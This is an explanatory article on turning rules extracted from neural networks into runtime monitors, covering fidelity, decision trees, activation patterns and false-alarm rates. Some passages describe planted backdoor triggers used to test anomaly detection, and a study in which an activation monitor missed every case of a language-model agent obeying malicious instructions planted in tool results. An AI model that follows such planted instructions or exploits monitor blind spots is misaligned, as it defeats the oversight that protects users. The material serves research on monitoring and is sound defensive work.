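# Extracted rule sets as runtime monitors of a neural network's reasoning

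## What an extracted rule set is and how it could raise an alarm

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a description that a person can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first method to 1988 and count 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed.

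Extracted rules are usually used for explanation. An engineer or a regulator reads them once and decides whether to trust the network. The rules can also serve as a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input or computation while the network is in use and can raise an alarm. This is appealing because a network can give the right answer for a strange reason, which a description of how the network normally works might help reveal when the answer alone would not.

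### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight set by training, adds up the results and converts the sum into another number, its activation. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

A made-up network decides whether to stop a pump. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: high pressure, high temperature, and stop button pressed. Neuron A gives pressure and temperature a weight of 1 each and the button a weight of 0. It switches on if the weighted sum reaches 1.5, which happens only when pressure and temperature are both high. Neuron B gives the button a weight of 1 and the other inputs a weight of 0, and switches on at 0.5. The output is "stop" if either neuron is on.

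Now suppose the engineers only have logs from days when nobody touched the button. Those four inputs are the reference set, the inputs whose processing counts as normal. From them the engineers build a decision tree, which is a chain of questions ending in an answer. The first question is whether the pressure is high. If it isn't, the answer is "run". If it is, the next question is whether the temperature is high too. If so, the answer is "stop"; otherwise it is "run".

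| Pressure high | Temperature high | Button pressed | Neuron A | Neuron B | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | off | off | run | run |
| yes | no | no | off | off | run | run |
| no | yes | no | off | off | run | run |
| yes | yes | no | on | off | stop | stop |
| no | no | yes | off | on | stop | run |
| yes | no | yes | off | on | stop | run |
| no | yes | yes | off | on | stop | run |
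| yes | yes | yes | on | on | stop | stop |

The tree matches the network on every input in the logs but on only one of the four inputs outside them. For that one, in the bottom row, both answers are "stop", but neuron B is on, and it was off throughout the logs.

### Two routes from a network to rules

The standard definition of rule extraction comes from Mark Craven's 1996 thesis, which Hailesilassie (2016) quotes in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*. Given a trained network and its training data, the task is to produce a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". There are two main ways to do this.

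One approach, called "pedagogical" in the literature, treats the network as a black box. It runs inputs through the network, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model to those outputs rather than to the true answers. The simpler model, such as the pump's tree, is called a surrogate because it imitates the network. The method doesn't examine the hidden layers, so their number doesn't matter, which is why Hailesilassie thought it the more promising approach for deep networks.

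The other route, "decompositional", looks inside the network and writes rules for each neuron. An early version searches for sets of inputs that are enough to switch a neuron on, trying single inputs first, then pairs, and so on. For neuron A, pressure and temperature each contribute 1, which is too little alone, but together they contribute 2, which is enough. This gives the rule IF pressure is high AND temperature is high THEN A is on. Neuron B needs only the button. Combining these with the rule for the output gives IF (pressure is high AND temperature is high) OR the button is pressed THEN stop. This rule is right on all eight inputs, including the four missing from the logs, because the weights contain information about the button that the logs lack.

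This approach requires a search through combinations of inputs. A neuron with n on-off inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion at n = 30. Real activations are graded, so someone also has to choose the threshold at which an activation counts as "on". *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a later attempt to get around the search problem, reports that methods of this kind typically scale only to very small networks. Hybrid methods, called "eclectic", inspect the neurons but produce rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

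How the rules are extracted matters for a monitor in a way that it doesn't for an explanation. A black-box surrogate has no terms for neurons, so it can't represent the change when the network reaches a familiar answer in a new way. Neuron-level rules at least contain terms that could describe it.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is right. The pump's tree has a fidelity of 100% on the logs and 62.5% on all eight inputs, so a fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs it covers. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the words "fidelity" and "completeness" on the grounds that other work often uses them for agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

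High fidelity does not imply accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear model to imitate a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The outputs were numbers, so the measure of agreement was R², roughly the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The surrogate therefore imitated the network closely but lost the network's accuracy advantage over an ordinary linear model.

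Another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on Californian house prices, is more worrying because, by this measure, an alarm based on disagreement would have flagged the wrong group of houses. The network was trained on the middle 80% of incomes, where fidelity was about 0.65. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29, although the network's error hardly changed (0.55 against 0.52). In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65 while the network's error grew by almost 80%.

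*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) also describes a stricter notion, "internal" fidelity, which is whether the surrogate matches the way the model arrives at its outputs. The paper describes this as notably hard to assess. One rough method is to check whether the surrogate and the model rank the input features in the same order of importance. A monitor of reasoning would need internal fidelity, which the usual fidelity figures don't measure.

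### Four things an alarm can mean

Somebody presses the button while the pump is cool and at low pressure. The network stops the pump, the tree's answer is "run", and an alarm goes off. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the alarm is for. It could mean any of the following:

- The output is wrong. Here it isn't: the pump should stop when somebody presses the button.
- The input is unfamiliar, that is, unlike the data the network learned from. A button press qualifies, whatever the network then does with it.
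- The internal route is unusual. Neuron B is on, and it never was before. The term for this will be a departure: an input on which the network reaches its output by a route not seen on the reference set, whether or not the output is wrong.
- The behaviour is forbidden. Suppose the site has a rule that the pump must never run at high pressure. The network breaks it in the second row of the table, by a perfectly familiar route.

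The first two differ, but people often treat them as the same because they assume that networks do well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counting how many of an image classifier's mistakes it would stop, across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for. Even then it missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most cases, because classifiers also get familiar images wrong. The detector also flagged images that the classifier labelled correctly. For example, brightened photographs might count as unfamiliar, but at a moderate setting one network still labelled 80% of them correctly, down from 94%.

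*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended operating conditions, one looked for images with odd brightness, colour or texture, and one looked for unusual values in the network's last layer before the output. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors stopped about half of those errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images without cause. The last-layer monitor uses values from inside the network, but the experiment scored it on wrong outputs, so the results don't show how often the network took an unusual route.

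European aviation guidance lists a learned system's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation as things to monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last still lacked a monitor and proposes one that checks which of 512 features inside a vision network are active. Using only 34 of them, the monitor scored 0.96 at separating abnormal cases from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the abnormal cases were crops with every corner of the runway outside the frame, so separating them amounts to noticing that the runway is missing, which is a fact about the input.

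Most experiments measure wrong outputs or unfamiliar inputs, even when the monitor reads neurons. A rule set that monitors reasoning would need to detect unusual routes to an output, which few experiments measure because there are no labels for them. We can check an answer against the truth, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that there is no comparable way to verify that a normal mechanism produced it.

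Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that come from internal mechanisms not at work on the reference set. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input, or process a bizarre one in the ordinary way. For example, if the pump's network had a humidity sensor with zero weight and the sensor gave a reading nobody had ever logged, the input would be new but the network would still reach its output by a familiar route.

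To get labels, researchers plant the anomaly themselves as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. A network might label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane, or because somebody has added a small checkerboard pattern that the network has learned to label "airplane". The output is the same in both cases, but the experimenter knows which mechanism produced it. ARC therefore calls this a clean setting, though it concedes that it is much more artificial than the distinctions one would eventually want to draw. ARC also proposes a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

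Researchers also have no settled definition of a "route". In the pump it was the pattern of neurons that were on. For large models, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that current methods can identify which internal features are active but not which mechanisms are, and that detecting anomalies requires some confidence about what counts as one mechanism. It also suggests that a readable description of each mechanism may be unnecessary as long as the anomaly can be detected. If so, readable rules would need to be useful for something besides detection, such as showing the person who receives the alarm what was odd.

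Detecting forbidden behaviour, unlike detecting unusual behaviour, doesn't require a definition of normal. In computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses "policy detection" for systems whose designers decide in advance what is undesirable, and "anomaly detection" for systems that treat anything unusual as suspect. A rule set can be used for either, which is one reason to check where a rule-based monitor's rules came from.

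### Three ways to build the alarm

The simplest design runs the surrogate alongside the network and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. In the pump example, the alarm fires in three of the four rows with the button pressed. It doesn't fire in the bottom row, where the network takes a new route but its output happens to match the surrogate's. This alarm can't detect a departure from the rules if the two outputs still match. The gap matters because catching right answers reached by the wrong route was much of the reason for wanting a monitor.

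A second design learns rules from normal data only, and raises an alarm when no rule matches. If the rules cover neurons A and B, the logs yield two patterns, both off and only A on, and the alarm fires in all four rows with the button pressed. This design treats everything in its reference set as normal, including the network's mistakes, and raises an alarm at anything else, even if it's rare but harmless. One of the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They found that leaving such images out when building a monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also notes that training sets often contain examples the network misclassifies. Dropping them makes sense for a monitor of wrong outputs, but it's less clear for a monitor of routes,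 since a network can reach a wrong answer by a normal route.

The last design uses rules extracted from failures. Suppose the button has a fault and sometimes stops a healthy pump. The engineers collect those incidents and extract a rule: IF B is on AND A is off THEN raise an alarm. Such a rule can be precise, but it covers only that fault, and the engineers can't extract it without examples of the failure. A rule's support is the number of inputs in the data that satisfy it, and a rule with a support of four may be a coincidence.

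The severity of the shortage may depend on the method. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied it for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe does the same job as a failure rule, but it computes a weighted sum instead of applying a readable condition. On spam and honesty detection, when positive examples were extremely scarce, adding large numbers of normal examples generally worked better than keeping the two classes equal in size. This is encouraging for monitors that learn from rare misbehaviour, but it may not carry over to extracted rules, because a rule's specific conditions must be chosen based on those few cases.

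### How many alarms are real

Two rates describe any of these alarms. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that raise it, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. For the three runway monitors together they come to about 48% and 39%. (The 31% above was a share of all images; as a share of the images that the network had got right, it is 39%.)

Many monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. A lower threshold raises both rates. To compare monitors without choosing one, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random real case gets a higher score than a random normal case, with ties counting half:

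AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the real case and S⁻ is the score of the normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A rule that either fires or doesn't has only two possible scores, so the formula reduces to ½(1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored the activations of a language-model agent that had read tool results containing planted malicious instructions, and tried to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. The test had fewer of these cases than Gao had required in advance, so the zero is an unreliable estimate. Still, the same problem can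 affect other monitors, because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few normal cases with the highest scores.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks one task ten times, and the checks are independent with a 5% false-positive rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao also calculates that setting a threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 independent normal cases.

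When real departures are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are real departures. The monitor detects 90% of departures and has a 5% false-positive rate, which for a yes-or-no alarm means an AUROC of 0.925. It raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones (5% of the 9,990 normal inputs), so under 2% of its alarms are real.

Better detection barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all 10, less than 2% of its alarms would be real. The false-positive rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusions, assuming a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about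 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to them.

The 500 false alarms may be acceptable for some uses. They are intolerable if an alarm shuts down the pump, but if it sends the input to a reviewer, the reviewer reads 509 inputs instead of 10,000 and finds 9 of the 10 departures, which could be worthwhile.

If a surrogate raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the network, its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs on which the two disagree. A tree with 95% fidelity on normal inputs, which sounds respectable for an explanation, therefore has the 5% false-positive rate in the example. For half its alarms to be real while it still catches nine in ten departures, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.91% on normal inputs.

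## Decision trees and rule lists that imitate the whole network

Surrogates for whole networks typically have a fidelity of about 80% to 98%, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off on about 2% to 20% of inputs. A few surrogates match the network on every input, so they would never set off this alarm, whether falsely or correctly.

### Rules read from the weights

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik used existing knowledge of a subject to set a network's initial weights, trained the network on examples, and then extracted rules from it. Alexander and Mozer describe the extraction in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. The method grouped similar weights and dropped the groups that made no difference to any training example. The remaining groups were meant to become "m-of-n" rules, which are true when at least m of n conditions hold, but often they didn't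 fit this form exactly. One rule, from a network trained to find where in DNA the copying of a gene begins, was a weighted sum of seven counts of matching letters, which is hardly easier to read than the neuron it described.

To find a readable rule for a neuron, Alexander and Mozer worked out the weights that an exact m-of-n rule would produce and chose the rule whose weights were closest to the neuron's own. For the DNA task they got a single rule, which is satisfied when at least five letters from a short list are in the right positions. The rule was right on 87.6% of test sequences and the network on 94.2%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 6.6%.

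In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun tested proposed rules against the whole network instead of describing neurons one at a time, because in an ordinary network a single neuron often doesn't stand for anything a person could name. Suppose the rule is that a robot arm is safe whenever one joint angle is below 90° and another is below 27°. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, starts by assuming that some input in this range gives the output "unsafe", and works out the interval in which each neuron's activation would then have to lie. Going back and forth through the layers, it narrows each interval to the values that fit with the neighbouring layers. If an interval ends up empty, no such input exists and the rule is certain to hold. To find rules, Thrun started from a single arm position and widened the range in small steps, testing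 the rule at each step.

These rules can't be wrong about the network, but they don't cover every position. For a network that modelled a real five-jointed arm, the first 10 rules covered 30% of all positions, 100 rules covered 48%, 1,000 covered 62% and 10,000 covered 84%. The rules got narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where the arm almost touches the table. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever no rule applied would therefore mostly flag positions close to the boundary, however the network processed them. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

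### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, accepted an approximate description in exchange for a short one. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network only as a black box that can label any input. It works as follows:

1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and labels each with the network's answer, ignoring the true one. All of them start in a single node.
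2. It picks the node where a further question would help most. The score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network there. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A node that 5% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.025 and has to wait.
3. It collects at least 1,000 examples for that node. An ordinary tree runs short of data in its lower branches, because every question divides what is left. TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy all the earlier questions on the path, and the network labels them.
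4. It chooses the question about a single feature that best separates the labels, and then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an m-of-n question.
5. It stops dividing a node once more queries show that almost every input there very probably gets the same answer. The whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

TREPAN's made-up inputs would not have added the missing question about the stop button to the pump's tree. TREPAN draws each feature's values at the frequencies found in the training data, and nobody had pressed the button in the logs, so it would never generate an input with the button pressed.

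Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer. On inputs held back for testing, fidelity was 95.9% for votes in the US Congress, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and 85.7% for the DNA task that Alexander and Mozer also tried. The trees had 9 to 12 questions on average. For the protein task, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the data needed 155 questions and was slightly less accurate. The trees are therefore good explanations for their size, but as monitors they would raise an alarm on between 4% and 14% of ordinary inputs.

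A larger tree might agree more often, and the limit of 15 was chosen to keep the tree readable. A monitor that no person has to read could exceed that limit, but it would lose some of its advantage over a second neural network trained to imitate the first.

### Deeper networks

Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit networks with few layers. DeepRED, by Zilke and colleagues, was an early attempt to handle deeper ones. It describes the output with rules about the last hidden layer, describes that layer with rules about the one before, and continues back to the inputs, then merges all these rules. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why merging can produce an unmanageable number of rules. It replaces each condition on a neuron with all the rules that can make it true, in every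 combination. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in ten ways, one step turns it into 1,000 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again.

Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by learning to predict directly from the inputs whether a complete rule about a hidden layer holds, so the numbers of replacement rules are only added together. Across six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, ECLAIRE produced more accurate and more readable rule sets than DeepRED with orders of magnitude less computing. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also rates it as much more efficient.

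Both methods use conditions on neurons as an intermediate step, then merge them into rules that go from inputs to outputs. These rules make clearer explanations, since people understand "thickness above 3" better than "neuron 12 above 0.4". But a monitor of the network's internal routes would need the conditions on neurons, which the merging removes.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) wanted a tree that copies what a network does but "works in a completely different way", because they thought it wise to give up on understanding individual hidden neurons. Each question in a soft decision tree is a weighted sum over the whole input, which gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers. They trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions. On handwritten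 digits, a tree with eight levels of questions got 96.8% right, compared with 94.5% when trained without the network's predictions and 99.2% for the network itself. The tree did much worse at recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, getting 81.0% right while the group of networks it learned from got 95.9%, so they disagreed on at least 14.9% of the letters.

Theoretical work suggests that extraction could be faster. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, using the network's internal representation as well as its answers. The guarantee assumes that the representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps linearly, which may not be true of a particular trained network.

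### Rules for a flight controller

An early safety application came from a NASA project that flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks in its control system. One of the networks kept learning during flight so it could adapt to failures such as a broken actuator. This made it hard to certify, since ordinary testing assumes that software doesn't change after deployment. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias studied whether extracted rules could help with verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its requirements and does what its users need.

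The network divided its input space into cells and assigned each input to the cell with the nearest centre. Darrah and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each variable among the training inputs in each cell. One resulting rule covers speeds from Mach 0.74 to 0.77 within a band of altitudes and two narrow ranges of angles, and gives the range of the aerodynamic coefficients that the network had learned for those conditions.

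They then compared the rules with the project's requirements documents. If somebody had initialized two of the network's neurons to zero, for example, some cells might include values that the aircraft never has in flight, and this would be visible in the rules' ranges. People read the rules before the flight to look for forbidden behaviour. The study did not run a monitor alongside the network to raise alarms.

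The study's evidence that the rules matched the network is weak. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of classifications in a standard set of 150 iris flowers. Darrah and colleagues were still working out how to measure accuracy on the flight data, which came from a simulator. A disagreement alarm would also work poorly for this network, because the rules describe the network only as it was when they were extracted. Once the network adapted to a damaged aircraft, as its designers intended, its outputs would start to differ from those of the rules.

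### What disagreement detects

The digit experiment limits how often the network can be at fault when it disagrees with its surrogate. The network was wrong on 0.8% of the images and the tree on 3.2%, so the tree was wrong and the network right on at least 2.4%. All of those images would raise alarms. However the remaining errors overlap, the network would be wrong in at most a quarter of the alarms.

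Lal and Mithal (2022) report enough figures in *NN2Rules* for a more direct test. They trained networks with nine hidden neurons on four yes-or-no tasks: whether somebody earns over $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable. They fitted a tree to each network's answers, using a simple version of TREPAN without the made-up inputs, and measured the tree's fidelity on all test inputs and on those the network got wrong. The last column below follows from the other three.

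| Task | Network's error rate | Inputs that raise an alarm | Network errors that raise an alarm | Alarms where the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14.6% | 5.1% | 14.5% | about 58% |
| Contraception | 35.3% | 6.4% | 9.6% | about 47% |
| Nursery | 1.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | about 90% |
| Cars | 3.8% | 4.9% | 61.5% | about 52% |

On three of the four tasks, most alarms came from the tree's mistakes rather than the network's. The exception was contraception, where the network was wrong about a third of the time, so even random alarms would have found an error that often. On the nursery task, where the network made few errors, nine in ten alarms were false even though the tree's fidelity was 98.4%. The alarm missed at least 85% of the network's errors on every task except cars, where the reported percentages suggest that the network made only 13 errors in the test.

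The alarm is of some use, because the network was wrong more often when the tree disagreed with it than when the tree agreed. Lal and Mithal count the tree's low fidelity on the network's errors as a defect, since engineers debugging a network want to understand those errors, but it is an advantage for an alarm. The experiment had no labels for departures, so these results apply only to wrong outputs.

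### Two circuits with the same outputs

Raising the fidelity would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't make the surrogate follow the network's reasoning. For example, Alexander and Mozer trained two differently built networks on "exclusive or", where the output is on if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. The first network had a single hidden neuron, which came on when both inputs were on. Its output was on when at least one input was on and the hidden neuron was off. The second had two hidden neurons. Such a network can have one neuron detect "a but not b" and the other detect "b but not a", with the output on if either neuron is on.

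| a | b | First network: H | Second network: J, K | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off, off | off |
| on | off | off | on, off | on |
| off | on | off | off, on | on |
| on | on | on | off, off | off |

Suppose the reference set is the first three rows, and then both inputs turn on. In the first network, H turns on for the first time, which counts as a departure. In the second, J and K are both off, as in the first row, so by the same standard the route is familiar.

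The two networks can't be distinguished by their inputs and outputs. A tree fitted to the outputs is therefore the same for both, and because it has 100% fidelity to each, it misses the departure in the first. Adding an alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help, because the input is equally new to both networks and the alarm would falsely flag the second.

### Trees that never disagree

An exact tree can contain that information if its tests are on neurons. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to build one. The construction is simplest for ReLU neurons, a common kind that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The tree tests whether each neuron's sum is positive, one neuron at a time. Once these tests identify the active neurons, the rest of the calculation reduces to a single linear formula, which is stored at the leaf. The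 tree gives the network's output on every input because it carries out the same calculation in a different order. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence formally for ReLU networks, and *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) continues the search for equivalent trees.

The obvious difficulty is size, since a first layer with 64 neurons gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Many branches can be removed without changing the tree's output because no input can meet their conditions, such as being both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute x², and removing such branches reduced its tree from 16 leaves to 5. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automated this pruning for networks that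 steer simple simulated machines, and converted each network to a tree in under a minute. Their trees grow only polynomially with layer width, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers, and their machines had only two or four inputs.

Chang and colleagues used the tree to prove properties of the controller in advance, such as that a car will reach the top of a hill, but the network still controlled the car. Some of these proofs were up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network. Comparing the tree's outputs with the network's at runtime would be pointless, since any difference would mean a bug in one of the programs.

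An exact tree still shows which branch an input took. Aytekin notes that training data probably won't reach every leaf, and suggests that inputs landing in an unreached leaf could be treated as invalid where the application permits. This alarm doesn't depend on disagreement between the tree and the network, and it too can be tested, using figures from Lal and Mithal. Their NN2Rules method finds the conditions under which each neuron is active, layer by layer, and produces a list of rules that matches the network on every input. They also tried a shorter list containing only the rules that at least one training input had used. Any input on which the shorter list fails to match the network must fall under one of the omitted rules.

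| Task | Rules in the full list | Rules used in training | Test inputs under an unused rule | Network errors under an unused rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 1.5% | 46.9% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 5.5% | 46.2% |

For the nursery network, an alarm on unused rules would fire about as often as the disagreement alarm did and catch nearly four times as many errors. For the income network, it would catch almost no errors. Income is hard to predict from a few census answers, so that network probably made most of its mistakes on common kinds of people, who were covered by frequently used rules.

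These rates don't cover unfamiliar routes to a "no", because the lists contain rules only for "yes". NN2Rules also considers the features in a fixed order, which Lal and Mithal acknowledge breaks one natural rule into several narrower ones. Some of the unused rules may therefore be fragments of a rule that training inputs often matched, and an alarm on such a fragment would reveal little about how the network reached its answer.

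Aytekin's network for x² shows the opposite failure. It was trained on numbers between −2.5 and 2.5, and it computes 3.47x − 2.83 for every input above 1. Given 100, it returns about 344 instead of 10,000. An alarm on unused branches would not go off, because training inputs above 1 take the same branch. This is correct for a monitor that detects departures from the network's usual computation, but anybody relying on the answer would need a separate check on the input.

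A monitor of this kind needs to store only the branches that the reference set reaches. Each input reaches one branch, so a million inputs require at most a million stored branches, even if the tree has 2⁶⁴ possible ones. But the alarm is useful only if new ordinary inputs keep landing in those same branches.

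## Stored activation patterns that define familiar processing

A new input is more likely to match a stored branch if the branch tests fewer neurons. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor that checks only whether each neuron in a single layer close to the output is on or off. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input produces a combination that no training input produced. They chose a late layer because neurons there generally represent high-level features of an image.

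### Building the stored set

After training, the method runs the training images through the network once more. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, the method records the layer's on-off pattern as a string of ones and zeros in a set for that class. In use, the monitor looks for a new image's pattern only in the set for the predicted class. A pattern common among handwritten 8s would still raise an alarm if the network predicted 3.

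Exact matching is usually too strict. A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about a trillion, and 60,000 training images can supply at most 60,000 of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that are nearly the same as a stored one. The measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two patterns differ, and γ is the largest distance that the monitor accepts. For a class c:

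Z(c, 0) = {pattern(x) : x is a training image of class c and the network's answer is c}

Z(c, γ) = {p : p differs from some pattern in Z(c, 0) at no more than γ positions}

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that the only pattern on record for some class is 001.

| New pattern | Distance from 001 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| 101 | 1 | alarm | accept | accept |
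| 011 | 1 | alarm | accept | accept |
| 000 | 1 | alarm | accept | accept |
| 100 | 2 | alarm | alarm | accept |
| 010 | 2 | alarm | alarm | accept |
| 111 | 2 | alarm | alarm | accept |
| 110 | 3 | alarm | alarm | alarm |

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that encodes a logical formula. To look up a pattern, the monitor starts at the top node, checks one neuron at each node and follows the matching arrow until it reaches "stored" or "not stored". The diagram merges identical parts and omits checks that don't affect the result, so it can hold a very large set compactly. A look-up takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns are in the set.

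The diagram also makes it easy to widen the set of accepted patterns. The formula for {001} is "neuron 1 off, neuron 2 off, neuron 3 on". Dropping the condition on neuron 1 leaves a formula that both 001 and 101 satisfy. Dropping the condition on neuron 2 instead adds 011, and dropping the one on neuron 3 adds 000. Joining the three shorter formulas with "or" gives the four patterns accepted at γ = 1, and repeating the step gives those accepted at γ = 2. The result is a rule over neurons, although a rule covering 40 neurons would be tedious to read.

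The pump network from earlier shows how widening can make the monitor miss an unfamiliar pattern. In the logs, the only pattern that led to "stop" had neuron A on and neuron B off, written 10. If somebody presses the button while the pump is cool, the pattern is 01, which differs from 10 at both positions, so the alarm goes off at γ = 0 and at γ = 1. If somebody presses it while pressure and temperature are both high, the pattern is 11, which differs at one position, so the alarm goes off at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1. This is the same departure that an alarm based on disagreement couldn't detect.

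In practice, a decision diagram can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the output for the class in question, measured by how much that output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. The values of the other neurons then never raise an alarm.

### Digits and traffic signs

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The monitor covered the network's last hidden layer, which has 40 neurons. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures.

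| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misread | Errors caught | Correctly read images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% | about 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% | about 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% | about 0.4% |

At γ = 0, for example, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and the network misread 10.70% of those, or 0.82% of all images. The network's overall error rate was 1.19%, so the monitor flagged 69% of the errors. In a set of 10,000 images, that is 766 alarms covering 82 of 119 errors. At γ = 2, the monitor raises only 60 alarms, but they cover just 19 of the errors.

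Cheng and colleagues recommend raising γ until an alarm on the validation images is likely to mean a wrong answer. But some of the 684 alarms at γ = 0 on digits the network classified correctly might mark right answers that it reached in an unusual way, and a monitor of reasoning would need to keep those alarms.

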